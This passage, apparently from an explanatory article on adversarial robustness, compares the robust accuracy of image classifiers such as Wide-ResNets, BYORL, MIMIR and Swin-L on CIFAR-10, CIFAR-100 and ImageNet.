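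Larger supervised networks score much higher. The highest scores in the collection are 73.71% on CIFAR-10, from a Wide-ResNet-94-16, and 42.66% on CIFAR-100, from a Wide-ResNet-70-16. The collection's newest models date from 2024, so the current state of the art may be higher. BYORL's $\ell_2$ result on CIFAR-10, 77.61% with extra images, beat the best supervised score of its time, but the collection now includes a network with 84.97%.

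On ImageNet, the best model has a robust accuracy of 59.68% at 4/255, about 14 points above BYORL. It comes from MIMIR, a method based on masked image modelling, where a network learns without labels by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. Training the final classifier still requires labels, so its score resembles an AFF result. The second-ranked model, from a broad study of robust classifiers, reaches 59.56% with the same architecture, a large vision transformer called Swin-L.
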